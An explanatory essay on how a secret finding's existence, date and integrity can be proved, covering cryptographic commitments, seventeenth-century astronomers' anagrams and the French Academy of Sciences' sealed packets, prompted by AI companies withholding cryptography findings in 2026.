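# Proving that a withheld result exists: sealed deposits, cryptographic commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

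## What must be proved about a finding that is kept secret

Proof that a withheld result exists is evidence, which others can check, that a person or organisation had a certain finding at a certain time, even though the finding stays secret temporarily or permanently. Seventeenth-century astronomers announced discoveries as anagrams, and the French Academy of Sciences stored sealed envelopes for authors who were not ready to publish. Since the 1980s, cryptographers have built digital equivalents in which a short string of characters replaces the envelope.

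This became a practical matter for AI companies in December 2026. Anthropic (2026) and its competitor OpenAI jointly stated that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the US government named the standards concerned or said whether the flaws weaken or break them.

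An outsider who hears such an announcement has to allow that the claim may be true, that the company may be mistaken, or that it may be boasting. AI-generated findings can be wrong. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an April 2026 essay by Schneier and David Lie, cites independent tests in which models that caught nearly every real software bug also reported plausible bugs in correct code. Boasting is possible too, since an alarming ability can impress investors, and Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes two companies preparing potentially record-breaking share offerings while they reassure governments about the risks of their models. Walsh (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI encryption scare was a PR stunt. It didn’t break anything*, bluntly accused Anthropic of this four days before the joint statement, but he was writing about different work, which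 Anthropic had published and other people could therefore read and criticise. Critics could not read the withheld findings. The government had referred to them in an announcement of its own, which makes pure invention unlikely but doesn't settle most of what an outsider would want to know.

### Six claims

A statement such as "we found a dangerous attack in October and are keeping it secret" combines several claims. They need different evidence, and a claimant can prove some of them even if the others are false.

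| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| Date: the document existed by a certain day | By that day, had the document left a trace that someone other than the author could see? |
| Integrity: it has not changed since | Does the document shown today match that trace to the last character? |
| Authorship or possession: the claimant wrote it, or holds it | Could someone who had merely copied the document, or the trace, make the same showing? |
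| Correctness: what it says is true | Do independent people who check the argument or run the attack get the stated result? |
| Severity: it could do serious harm in the world | What could an attacker do with it that existing defences would not stop and existing methods do not already allow? |
| Completeness: it is the whole of what the claimant found | Can an outsider count the findings and the failures that the claimant has not shown? |

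These six tests are the measure for each method in the later sections.

The test for date follows a principle from a 1992 paper on digital time-stamping by Dave Bayer, Stuart Haber and Stornetta. To show that a document existed before some moment, its author must cause an observable event that depends on the document. To show that it was written after some moment, the author must include something nobody could have predicted earlier, such as that morning's headlines. Most methods of sealing do only the first, so they can show that a company had a finding by 1 December but not whether it already had the finding in June.

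Evidence of a document's date is usually also evidence of its integrity, but not always. Haber and Stornetta, who worked at the telephone-industry laboratory Bellcore, mention the old trick of mailing a letter to oneself and leaving it unopened. The postmark is evidence of the date, and the unbroken flap is evidence of integrity. Someone who posts an empty, unsealed envelope and fills it a year later has a genuine postmark on a false document. Digital time-stamping prevents this. According to *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management*, a valid certificate shows that a document existed in exactly its current form at the stated time. It does not show who wrote the document, since a thief can time-stamp a stolen manuscript as easily as its author can. For a dangerous attack, possession may matter more than authorship, because the people who must defend against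 it care much more about whether the claimant can carry it out than about who thought of it.

Some kinds of finding are harder to prove correct than others. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* presented two attacks found with an AI model, one on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and one on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), observed that the HAWK attack is extremely easy to verify. It runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so the discoverer can share the code and let anyone watch it recover keys and sign chosen messages. The AES attack is a subtle speed-up that can't be demonstrated in this way. A proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, helps, but a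 human expert still has to confirm that the theorem as written means what its author intends.

Both attacks were real advances, but according to Anthropic neither affected any system in use. A finding can therefore be correct without being severe. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to*, makes the same distinction for cryptography in general. Encryption relies on hardness assumptions, which are beliefs that certain mathematical problems take impossibly long to solve. Weakening an assumption does not necessarily break the standard built on it. A proof that P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Knodel adds that even such a proof would matter for encryption only to the extent that the solving was efficient in practice.

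Severity is also a matter of judgement, unlike date and integrity. The public ledger in which Anthropic (2026) records software flaws can hold three severity ratings for the same flaw, from Anthropic's model, an outside security firm and the software's maintainers. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that in early December 2026, after mixed messages about encryption from government and industry, even cybersecurity experts struggled to work out how serious the threat was.

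Completeness is the claim that announcements most often leave out. When Anthropic restricted its model Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations because of its skill at exploiting software flaws, Schneier and Lie complained that the public had seen a "highlight reel". Anthropic had reported that the model's severity ratings agreed with those of security contractors 89 per cent of the time, but not how often the model raised a false alarm. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed a similar gap when OpenAI published solutions to ten mathematical problems on which the main result had not improved for at least a decade, at a stated cost of under $2,000 each. OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had attempted at that cost without solving them. If there were ninety, the cost per solution would be up to $20,000 once the failed attempts were included.

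Failed attempts don't make the ten proofs any less valid or a working attack any less dangerous. Omitting the failures matters when the claim is about how reliable the claimant or its model is, or how well it predicts events.

### A prediction in a locked box

Many methods for sealing a finding rely on what cryptographers call a commitment. Suppose that in January Maria writes on a slip of paper the name of the football club she expects to win the league. She padlocks the slip in a box, gives the box to her friend Tom and keeps the key. When the season ends in May, she gives him the key. *Commitment Schemes and Zero-Knowledge Protocols* (Damgård and Nielsen, 2008) introduces the idea with a similar padlocked box, and *Theory and Practice of Secret Commitment* (Halevi, 1997) describes the same two stages, handing over the box and later the key.

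The locked box is the commitment. It is a token outside Maria's control that fixes a secret document now so that others can check it later. Tom cannot read the slip until he has the key, a property called hiding. Maria cannot replace the slip because Tom has the box, a property called binding. Maria opens the commitment when she hands over the key and Tom reads the slip. With digital commitments, the token is usually public, so anyone can take Tom's role. The contents can also be something other than a prediction. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) gives a statement or a dataset as examples.

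In the digital version, Maria runs a public procedure on her message *m* and a random number *r*, and publishes the result, *C* = Commit(*m*; *r*). To open the commitment, she publishes *m* and *r*, and anyone can repeat the calculation and check that it gives *C*. Hiding means that *C* reveals nothing about *m*. Binding means that Maria cannot feasibly find a different message that gives the same *C*, whatever random number she uses with it.

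Each property can fail while the other holds. If the box is glass, Maria still can't change her slip, but Tom can read it in January. A digital procedure that leaves out the random number has the same flaw. The league has perhaps twenty clubs, so Tom can compute the token for each of them and see which one matches. Damgård and Nielsen set it as an exercise to prove that a perfectly binding scheme without randomness cannot hide anything. If the box is instead steel, with a secret hatch that Maria can reach when she visits, Tom learns nothing before May, but Maria can swap her slip for one naming the champions once she knows who they are.

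A coin toss by telephone, an example from the computer scientist Manuel Blum, shows how each failure allows cheating. Maria picks a random bit, 0 or 1, and sends Tom a commitment to it. Tom replies with a random bit of his own. Maria then opens her commitment, and she wins if the two bits are equal. Without hiding, Tom can read Maria's bit and pick the opposite one. Without binding, Maria can wait for Tom's bit and open her commitment to match it. With both properties, the toss is fair as long as at least one player is honest.

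Damgård and Nielsen show that two parties who only exchange digital messages cannot make both properties hold against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Say Maria has committed to Rovers. If the token hides her choice perfectly, some random number must exist that would have produced the same token from United; otherwise Tom could rule out United by trying every number. But with unlimited computing power, Maria could find that number and open the commitment as United. So a designer makes one property unconditional and bases the other on a mathematical problem that nobody is known to be able to solve.

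The choice matters when the secret is itself an attack on cryptography. One of Damgård and Nielsen's schemes hides perfectly, but its binding relies on RSA, a widely used encryption system. The token for a bit *b* is *y*<sup>*b*</sup>*r*<sup>*q*</sup> mod *n*, where *n*, *q* and *y* are public and *r* is the random number. Someone who can break RSA can find an *x* for which *x*<sup>*q*</sup> = *y* mod *n*, and can then open a token for 0, made with *r*, as a token for 1, made with *r*/*x*. A company that claimed to have secretly broken RSA would therefore persuade nobody with this kind of commitment, because if the claim were true, it could open the token either way.

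Even a flawless commitment does not prove most of the six claims. Before May, Tom has no evidence that anything is written on the slip in his box. After the opening, he knows that the slip is the original one, and he knows its date because he remembers when the box arrived. He still does not know whether Maria thought of the prediction herself, or whether she gave nineteen other friends boxes with slips that each named a different club.

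### Reasons for sealing, and the people to convince

Which of the claims matter depends on why someone seals a finding and who has to believe it. A scientist who wants priority has to convince rivals, usually after she has published. She needs to prove the finding's date, integrity and authorship. She doesn't need to prove correctness in advance, because her rivals will check the work once they can read it, and severity seldom matters. Haber and Stornetta describe how inventors do this with a laboratory notebook, which, when kept according to an established procedure, supports a claim to have had an idea on or before a given date.

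When legal rights are at stake, the proof must convince a court, and the law may define what counts as proof. In the European Union, a qualified electronic time stamp, which must meet requirements set by law, carries a presumption that its date is accurate and that the data have not changed. In a 2025 regulation, the European Commission described the purpose of these stamps as ensuring the same two things. An opponent can still argue in court that somebody else made the invention or that it does not work.

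These needs are reversed when a result is withheld for safety. Bischoff reports in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that Google kept a quantum computing result secret to prevent misuse. In such a case, the claimant has to convince those who would pay for new defences, and eventually the public. They need to know that the finding is correct and how severe it is while the document is still closed, but its exact date is of little use to them. This is the hardest case because the most natural evidence of correctness is what the claimant wants to hide.

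Others seal records so that someone can hold them to account later. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) considers an insurance company that passes an audit of its AI model and might then secretly replace it. The paper has the company commit to the audited model, so that customers can detect a switch without seeing the model itself. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) applies the idea to arms control. The commitments are unreadable when a state submits them, and their order does not reveal which warhead each one concerns. The state can later open chosen fields, such as a location, and keep the rest sealed. For an inspector or a regulator, integrity and completeness matter most, since even an accurate record is of limited use if it omits half the warheads.

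A claimant can also give some audiences more access than others. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept that many details about AI safety should stay confidential, but point out that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. They want independent auditors to examine the non-public material and give full reports to company boards and sometimes regulators, and shortened or redacted ones to everyone else. An auditor who reads the sealed document can judge its correctness and severity directly, but members of the public who see only a token must trust the auditor on both until the document is opened. The token can at best let them confirm the document's date and integrity at that point.

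## Anagrams and ciphers as claims of priority

Seventeenth-century astronomers used anagrams to commit to discoveries they had not yet disclosed. An astronomer wrote the discovery as a short sentence, usually in Latin, rearranged the letters and sent the anagram to colleagues. If a rival later announced the same discovery, the astronomer could reveal the sentence, and anyone who had kept the anagram could check that the letters matched.

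The first scientific journals appeared in 1665. Before then, an astronomer with a new finding could write letters or wait until he had enough for a book. Telescopes were poor, and a strange shape might turn out to be a fault in the glass, so he risked embarrassment if he announced it too soon. But if he waited to check, somebody else might claim the discovery first. An anagram let him claim the date of his discovery while he kept observing.

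Authors kept using anagrams after journals appeared, because they also distrusted the people who handled their claims. The historian Mario Biagioli (2012), in *From ciphers to confidentiality*, argues that any procedure for establishing priority gives an editor, a referee or a clerk a chance to take the idea. In January 1675, the Dutch astronomer Christiaan Huygens sent an anagram about a new watch to Henry Oldenburg, who edited the journal of the Royal Society in London, and did not describe the mechanism until three weeks later. Safety was an older motive. According to the British Society for the History of Mathematics, in *Scientific Challenges and Encryption of Discoveries in the 17th Century Rational Mechanics*, the medieval friar Roger Bacon used anagrams to conceal dangerous findings such as a recipe for gunpowder.

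These are the best-known examples:

| Author and subject | Letters as circulated | Solution | Sent or printed | Opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galileo, Saturn | smaismrmilmepoetaleumibunenugttauiras | *Altissimum planetam tergeminum observavi* (I have observed the highest planet to be triple) | August 1610 | November 1610 |
| Galileo, Venus | Haec immatura a me iam frustra leguntur o.y. | *Cynthiae figuras aemulatur mater amorum* (the mother of loves imitates the shapes of the Moon) | December 1610 | January 1611 |
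| Huygens, Saturn's moon | Admovere oculis distantia sidera nostris vvvvvvv ccc rr h n b q x | *Saturno luna sua circunducitur diebus sexdecim horis quatuor* (a moon circles Saturn in 16 days and 4 hours) | 1655 | March 1656 |
| Huygens, Saturn's ring | aaaaaaa ccccc d eeeee g h iiiiiii llll mm nnnnnnnnn oooo pp q rr s ttttt uuuuu | *Annulo cingitur, tenui, plano, nusquam cohaerente, ad eclipticam inclinato* (it is circled by a thin, flat ring, nowhere touching, inclined to the ecliptic) | March 1656 | 1659 |
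| Hooke, springs | ceiiinosssttuv | *Ut tensio, sic vis* (as the extension, so the force) | 1675 | 1678 |
| Newton, calculus | 6a 2c d æ 13e 2f 7i 3l 9n 4o 4q 2r 4s 9t 12v x | *Data aequatione quotcunque fluentes quantitates involvente, fluxiones invenire, et vice versa* (how to get the fluxions from an equation that contains fluents, however many, and how to go back again) | October 1676 | 1687 |

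### Galileo's two anagrams

Galileo first saw Saturn's odd shape in July 1610. He described it in plain words to the court of his patrons, the Medici, and asked them to keep it secret. *The Study of Saturn's Rings, 1610-1675* (Van Helden, 1970) quotes the letter, in which Galileo explained that they would then know nobody had observed it before him. Others, including Johannes Kepler in Prague and the Jesuit astronomers in Rome, received only the 37 scrambled letters.

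Kepler tried to solve Galileo's anagram. He had already suggested in print that Mars might have two moons, since the Earth has one and Galileo had just found four around Jupiter. He arranged the letters into *Salve umbistineum geminatum Martia proles*, or "Hail, twin companionship, children of Mars". Kepler called the verse uncouth in a preface translated in *The Sidereal Messenger of Galileo Galilei*, and *umbistineum* is not a Latin word. In England, Thomas Harriot looked for a sentence about the Moon's shadow. Kepler published his attempt that autumn. The Emperor Rudolf II asked for the real meaning, and Galileo supplied it on 13 November, about three months after he had sent the anagram.

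The anagram proved that Galileo believed Saturn was triple by August 1610, which supported his claim to have seen the shape first. But Saturn is not triple. The Jesuit Christopher Clavius wrote that December that his own instrument showed only an oblong planet. In 1612, Galileo returned to Saturn after a break of more than two months and found it perfectly round. He wondered whether the planet had devoured its children, or whether his lenses had deceived him all along. He had been looking at a ring that his telescope was too weak to show clearly, and in 1612 the ring was edge-on to the Earth.

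His second anagram concealed a correct and more important discovery, that Venus goes through phases like the Moon's. This is strong evidence that Venus circles the Sun. This time the scrambled letters formed a sentence, roughly "I now read these unripe things in vain", with an *o* and a *y* left over. Italian Journal's *Men Who “See” Stars* recounts that Kepler tried again, but came up with a solution about a red spot on Jupiter instead.

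Galileo revealed the solution to this anagram after three weeks, when he had become "quite certain". Biagioli notes that if a rival had announced the phases during those weeks, Galileo could have revealed it sooner and taken the credit for a discovery he had not yet finished making. He could also have kept quiet if later observations had gone against him.

### Huygens on Saturn

Huygens discovered Saturn's largest moon, now called Titan, in March 1655. He hid the discovery in an anagram made of a line from Ovid about bringing distant stars closer to our eyes, followed by the leftover letters. As the Dutch academy of sciences, KNAW, explains in *Huygens and Titan, Saturn's moon* (2012), this protected his claim while he went on observing. He published the solution a year after the discovery. The orbital period he gave was about five hours too long, but he kept the credit. According to Van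 Helden, observers in England and Danzig had seen the moon earlier but had taken it for a fixed star, so they could not have written the sentence that Huygens hid.

The pamphlet that revealed the solution to this anagram ended with another one, about the ring. According to KNAW, Huygens was not yet absolutely sure of his hypothesis, which he had reached by reasoning while the ring was edge-on and invisible. He listed the letters in alphabetical order so that their arrangement could give no clue to the words. His book *Systema Saturnium* gave the solution and the supporting argument three years later. Most astronomers did not fully accept the theory until about 1670, and only after several adjustments. The anagram helped show when Huygens had the idea, but he still had to persuade other astronomers that it was correct.

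### Hooke and Newton

Robert Hooke, the Royal Society's experimenter, was quarrelling with Huygens and Oldenburg when he printed four anagrams at the back of a book in 1675. According to BSHM, he had come to distrust the Society's own register of discoveries. Beside one anagram he wrote that it contained the true theory of "elasticity or Springness". In 1678 he revealed the solution, now known as Hooke's law, that the force in a spring is proportional to how far it is stretched. His priority claim only partly succeeded, since mathematicians on the Continent called the law Leibniz's theorem. Hooke never revealed the solution to the anagram about arches. It became known decades later, and states that a rigid arch stands in the shape of a hanging line turned upside down.

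Isaac Newton put his anagram in a letter of 24 October 1676, which Oldenburg forwarded to the German mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz the following spring. Newton described some uses of his method, such as finding tangents and maxima, and then wrote that he preferred to conceal its foundation. Purdue University has posted the passage and explains that fluents are changing quantities and fluxions are their rates of change. In modern terms, the hidden sentence is about differentiating and integrating.

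Leibniz published his own calculus in 1684, and Newton printed the solution to the anagram in his *Principia* three years later. Newton recalled in a draft transcribed by The Newton Project that by 1695 the English mathematician John Wallis was citing the letters of 1676 as proof that Newton had explained the method to Leibniz. Leibniz might have learned something from the rest of the letters, but he could not have learned the method from the anagram, because even its solution only names a problem and does not explain how to solve it. The solution is also weak evidence that Newton had the method, since anyone who wanted to solve that problem could have written the sentence. The quarrel went on for decades, and the modern consensus is that the two men invented the calculus independently.

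### How well an anagram hides

What an anagram makes public is a count of letters. Hooke's contains three *i*'s, three *s*'s, two *t*'s and six other letters that occur once each. Fourteen different letters could stand in 14! orders, but swapping two identical letters changes nothing, so the number of distinct arrangements is

14! / (3! · 3! · 2!) = 1,210,809,600.

A reader in 1675 who tried one arrangement of Hooke's letters a second would have needed 38 years to go through them all. There are only about 2<sup>30</sup> arrangements, or 30 bits, so a computer that checks ten million a second finishes in two minutes. Checking the results against a Latin dictionary would then eliminate nearly all of them, and Hooke's label would help to pick out the right sentence from the rest.

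This kind of search is harder for longer sentences. Galileo's 37 letters about Saturn have roughly 1.2 × 10<sup>33</sup> arrangements, far too many to list, although a solver can greatly reduce the work by combining whole Latin words, as Kepler did.

The other weakness of an anagram is that anyone who guesses the sentence can confirm the guess by counting letters, as Tom could with the football clubs. A longer sentence does not fix this, and an anagram has no random ingredient, or salt, to prevent it. Galileo's only protection was that a rival who suspected a triple Saturn would still have had to guess his exact wording.

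In 1690, Leibniz announced that he had found the curve of a hanging chain and would give others until the end of the year to find it too. Huygens sent him a deliberately easy cipher, made largely of the first letters of the words in his solution. Leibniz, who knew the answer, read it at once and noticed that Huygens had *x*²*y*² = *a*⁴ − *a*²*y*² for a curve used in the construction, where he had a plus sign instead of the minus. Both versions worked. Huygens wanted everyone to exchange ciphers before solutions, because a person who receives a readable solution first can pretend to have had it already. He asked for Leibniz's cipher several times but never got one.

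### Other sentences from the same letters

Kepler's verse about Mars uses all 37 of Galileo's letters, with none missing and none left over. As an opening of the anagram, it is therefore just as valid as Galileo's own sentence. Suppose that an astronomer had found two moons of Mars in October 1610. Galileo could have produced Kepler's line, or a more elegant one, and claimed that he had known about them since August. His correspondents would have checked the letters and found a perfect match. (Mars does have two moons, but nobody saw them until 1877.)

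An anagram is thus neither reliably hiding nor reliably binding, and changing its length to improve one property weakens the other. A short sentence is easy to search for, while a long one gives its author more letters to rearrange into a different claim later. Wallis saw the second danger and in 1668 proposed an international standard for ciphers, so that nobody could give one a meaning its author had not intended. Huygens had already suggested a limit of sixty letters, though his own anagram about the ring has sixty-two.

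Biagioli points out that an author who sends an anagram to more people gets better evidence of its date, but also gives more people the chance to crack it. The recipients only had to remember when the letter came, so they did not need to understand astronomy.

They did need to copy the letters correctly. The Scottish physicist David Brewster complained in 1847 that one letter too many or too few could destroy an anagram's meaning. Newton's anagram has eight *t*'s in MathPages' *The Fundamental Anagram of Calculus* and nine in Purdue's version, and the solution requires nine. The Swiss mathematician Jacob Bernoulli's 1691 cipher about the bending of beams was published with one letter missing and two wrong.

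Brewster believed that hardly anyone had used anagrams for discoveries since the seventeenth century, and Biagioli, in a preliminary search, found no eighteenth-century examples used to claim priority. By then, academies were offering to keep secrets for authors. The Royal Society began accepting sealed notes in 1668, and in 1669 Huygens sent it fourteen anagrams of his discoveries and asked it to keep them to secure his priority. An author who trusted the Society not to break the seal could deposit a complete account instead of a sixty-letter anagram.

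## Sealed envelopes at the French Academy of Sciences

The French Academy of Sciences accepts documents in sealed envelopes, records the date each one arrives and keeps them closed. It calls such an envelope a *pli cacheté*, or sealed packet. This is a sealed deposit, a closed document that an author leaves with a custodian, a person or body whom others trust to keep it, date it and not alter it. The author publishes no letters that a rival could count or that the author could later rearrange, so both hiding and binding depend on the custodian.

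### How a deposit works

According to the Académie des sciences' *Règlement des plis cachetés* (2004), sealed packets exist to give a definite date to the discoveries they are "supposed" to contain, without publishing them. The word "supposed" fits, because the Academy accepts packets without looking inside.

The author writes a name and address on an envelope no larger than 38 by 25 by 1.5 centimetres. The author may add a title and seal the envelope with wax, but the Academy refuses adhesive tape. The author puts this packet inside a second envelope and sends it to the Academy's permanent secretaries, with a letter asking them to accept it. The secretariat then writes the date of acceptance and a serial number on the packet, in a special register and on a receipt that it sends to the author. Nobody may deposit more than two packets a year.

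Once two years have passed, the author can request an opening by sending a signed request with the original receipt. A commission opens and reads the packet, consults outside experts if it wishes, and tells the author its decision. The Academy keeps the opened papers. The author can instead withdraw the packet at any time, in which case the Academy returns it unopened and notes the date of withdrawal on the packet and in the register. After the author's death, the heirs can request an opening but not a withdrawal. After a hundred years, the Academy can open the packet without anyone's permission and may destroy whatever it does not think worth keeping.

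The Academy's 2025 rules keep most of this procedure, including the numbered register, the receipt, the two-year wait and the limit of two packets a year. Authors must now use registered post, which the 2004 rules did not mention. This slightly strengthens the evidence, since the post office makes its own record of the date.

### From the Bernoulli brothers to 18,000 packets

Mathematicians were leaving packets with the Academy before it had a formal procedure for them. In 1696, Johann Bernoulli challenged others to find the curve down which an object slides from one point to a lower one in the shortest time. The Marquis de l'Hospital gave the Academy's secretary a sealed solution on 16 March 1697, then opened it and read it out on 13 April. Edgardo Carosella and Pierre Buser, the president and a former president of the commission that opens the packets, describe this in Pour la Science (2013).

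Johann's great rival was his brother Jacob, who had published the misprinted cipher about bending beams. Jacob replied with a problem about which curve of a given length encloses the largest area. On 1 February 1701, Johann sent his solutions to the Academy in one of the earliest sealed packets and asked it to keep the packet closed until Jacob had published his. That way, neither brother could accuse the other of copying. But Carosella and Buser write that Johann was unable to solve the problem correctly, so the packet seems to have contained a mistake.

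The regular series began in 1735, when one of the Academy's main jobs was to examine machines. The Academy had approved 377 since 1666, and approval gave the maker an exclusive right to exploit the invention. Inventors worried about theft before approval. In the first packet the modern commission opened, its author begins with his fear that the workman building his machines would give away the design. Commercial use of this kind faded after 1844, when a French law stopped inventors from relying on a packet that they had opened only after a patent application.

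The Academy received about six packets a year until 1830 and about 95 a year from then until 1983. By 2012, the total had passed 18,000. Among the people who wrote some 7,000 packets from the two centuries up to 1960, Carosella and Buser counted about 1,500 engineers, 1,400 doctors, 1,360 professors and researchers, 800 members of the Academy, 400 military officers and 280 artisans. The Academy still receives about 50 packets a year. Julien Pomart, one of the heads of its archives, says in *France's sealed scientific secrets are unlocked 100 years after submission* (The Connexion) that almost all of them now come from people outside universities and research institutions.

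Only a small fraction of authors asked for their packets to be opened or returned, so the closed ones piled up. In 1976, at the urging of its permanent secretary Paul Germain, the Academy set up the commission to open them after a hundred years. The archivists now open packets three times a year. Most of what they find is of little scientific use. When the insect phylloxera was destroying French vineyards in the nineteenth century, people all over the country deposited proposed cures, but hardly any suggested the one that worked, grafting French vines onto resistant American plants. Pomart remembers a scheme from the 1920s for detecting fraud on the Paris metro. A few depositors sent objects, including a coffee substitute and a flask from 1760 that was still sealed in 2013.

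Some depositors wanted to keep their work secret rather than establish priority. In 1885, the physiologist Étienne-Jules Marey deposited a method for training soldiers to shoot at moving targets, which he wanted only the French army to have. The Royal Society in London provided a similar service during the Second World War. According to Enerzine, the physicist James Chadwick sent it sealed papers on nuclear fission by Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski because he feared they were too sensitive to publish.

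### Doeblin's notebook

Wolfgang Doeblin, a German-born mathematician serving in the French army, sent the packet that did most for its author's reputation. During the winter of 1939–40, he worked in an exercise book on Kolmogorov's equation, which describes how the probable position of a diffusing particle changes over time. MacTutor's *Wolfgang Doeblin* recounts that he sent the work to the Academy in February 1940, when people expected a German invasion that spring. He killed himself in June, when German troops were minutes from the village where he was.

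Nobody looked for Doeblin's packet for half a century, because hardly anyone knew it existed. The mathematician Jean-Pierre Kahane, who represented the Academy's mathematics section in 2000, recounts in *L'affaire Doeblin* (2006) how it came to light. The historian of mathematics Bernard Bru was preparing a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of Doeblin's death when he found a letter mentioning the deposit in another mathematician's papers. The Academy needed the consent of Doeblin's brother to open the packet early. The first attempts to get it failed, but Buser eventually persuaded him. Without the letter and the brother's consent, the packet could have stayed closed until 2040.

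The envelope contained a school notebook full of crossings-out. Bru reconstructed the text, and the probability theorist Marc Yor worked out how it fitted with Doeblin's earlier research. Both were amazed by how far Doeblin had anticipated later work by Kiyosi Itô and Joseph Doob, two founders of the modern theory of random processes. The Academy published the notebook in a special issue of its journal in December 2000, with 44 pages of Doeblin's text and 48 pages of introduction and notes by Bru. In *Comments on the life and mathematical legacy of Wolfgang Doeblin* (2002), Bru and Yor translated the main results into English and discussed their importance for the present understanding of one-dimensional diffusions.

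The deposit was excellent evidence of the date. The Academy registered the notebook in February 1940 and Itô's work dates from the mid-1940s, so nobody had to rely on a friend's memory. There was also good evidence that Doeblin was the author, since he had mentioned the packet in a letter and had published short notes on the same equation in 1938 and 1940. But the Academy's register could not show that the mathematics was correct or important, and two specialists had to establish that by reading the notebook. The secrecy also prevented other mathematicians from using the results for sixty years.

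### Disputes over sound and ether

Édouard-Léon Scott de Martinville used his packet while he was alive to answer a rival. He had invented a device that traced sound vibrations with a flexible stylus attached to a membrane, and he deposited a description of it on 26 January 1857. In July 1861, he learned that a foreign scientist had shown the Academy tracings made with the middle ear of a freshly decapitated dog. Scott replied that the experiment rested on his own idea, and he asked the Academy to open the packet so that there could not be "the slightest doubt" (translated in Feaster, 2009, *Édouard-Léon Scott de Martinville's 1861 Communication to the Academie des Sciences*).

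The Academy did so at its meeting of 15 July. The permanent secretary initialled the note inside to record which pages had come out of the packet, and the members sent it to three commissioners for examination. When Scott reprinted the note in a book in 1878, he dropped some words and changed others. Modern editors have listed the differences.

The packet was strong evidence that Scott had the idea by January 1857, more than four years before the demonstration with the dog's ear. It did not cover his later improvements. For those he relied on witnesses, and sent the Academy a tracing of a song that two scientists had signed and dated in September 1860. (The same batch included a tracing of "Au clair de la lune", which American researchers turned back into sound in 2008.) The packet also could not show how much of the idea was originally his. Two of the three commissioners, Claude Pouillet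 and Victor Regnault, had supported his work, and he thanked both of them in his letter. Their friendship with him made them less than ideal judges of his contribution, though it did not affect the date on the packet.

A sealed packet came too late to settle the dispute over who discovered ether anaesthesia. On 16 October 1846, the dentist William Morton gave the first successful public demonstration at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston. A few days later, Charles Jackson, a local physician and chemist, claimed that he had made the discovery and taught Morton about it. Baker's *The Ether War* describes the decades of argument that followed.

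Jackson also put his claim in a letter to the geologist Élie de Beaumont in Paris. He wrote that he had persuaded a dentist in Boston, whom he did not name, to give ether to patients having teeth pulled. According to Garrison, Morton and Norman's *An Interactive Annotated World Bibliography of Printed and Digital Works*, Jackson dated the letter 13 November, the day after he and Morton received a joint patent, but for no known reason did not post it until 1 December. It reached Beaumont on 28 December, and he kept it closed until the Academy's meeting of 18 January 1847. Under today's rules, a packet deposited on 28 December would have had to stay shut until the end of 1848.

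Even the date Jackson wrote on the letter was four weeks after Morton's demonstration, so the letter could not show that he had known about ether first. It was only an early statement of his side. The Academy used the letter when it divided the honour in 1850, giving each man 2,500 francs, Jackson for his observations and experiments on the effects of ether and Morton for introducing the method into surgery. Neither man was satisfied. Most modern historians of medicine favour Morton, for reasons that have little to do with the letter.

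### Pasteur's reply to a paper he had just read

By 1869, Louis Pasteur was a famous chemist and a member of the Academy. He had spent four years studying pébrine, a disease that was killing silkworms in southern France, when an Austrian team published findings on it on 15 July. Pasteur read them on 20 July and, on 26 July, deposited a sealed packet that disputed the Austrian conclusions point by point, with photographs taken through a microscope. He wrote that he wanted to avoid any argument over priority.

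The deposit did not prove that Pasteur had reached his conclusions before the Austrians published theirs. It answers their paper in such detail that he must have written it after seeing the paper, and so after 15 July. The register shows that it existed by 26 July. Few packets have both an earliest and a latest date. Carosella and Buser suspect that Pasteur knew he did not have priority and wanted to come as close to it as he could.

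Depositing the packet was a sensible precaution that took little effort. If the Austrians had later accepted Pasteur's objections and presented them as their own, he could have shown that he already had them in July. That didn't happen, and a book published the next year reached the same conclusions as the packet, so he never needed to open it. The commission opened it in 1988. Three of his earlier packets, on tartrates and on substances that rotate polarised light, had stayed closed until 1963, probably because nobody had challenged his priority there either.

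### Packets that protected mistakes

René Blondlot, a physicist at Nancy, announced a new kind of radiation in 1903 and named it N-rays after his city. The idea was plausible at the time, because Wilhelm Röntgen had discovered X-rays only eight years earlier and physicists were still finding new kinds of radiation. Oddly, though, nearly everything seemed to give off N-rays except green wood and certain treated metals. The evidence for them was a faint brightening of a screen, which an observer had to judge by eye in the dark.

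English and German laboratories could not reproduce the effect, so the journal *Nature* asked the American physicist Robert Wood to visit Nancy. During a demonstration, Wood secretly removed the aluminium prism that the apparatus needed to work. Blondlot's assistant still saw the rays. When Wood tried to put the prism back, the assistant noticed the movement and thought Wood was removing it. This time the assistant saw no rays, although the prism was in place. *Nature* published Wood's account in September 1904, and interest soon collapsed. In all, more than 300 papers on the subject appeared over three years.

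Blondlot presented fourteen notes on N-rays to the Academy in 1903 and 1904. For four of them, he had deposited sealed packets with very similar titles weeks or months earlier. Other researchers deposited packets too, and some were still arriving in early 1905. N-rays do not exist, so nobody wanted to contest the priority of Blondlot or his colleagues, and they never asked the Academy to open their packets.

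If the rays had been real, the packets could have given Blondlot a few weeks or months of priority. They were good evidence that he believed in N-rays on certain dates. The seals hid the contents from critics as well as rivals. Other laboratories could test his claims, and Wood could refute them, only because Blondlot had also published.

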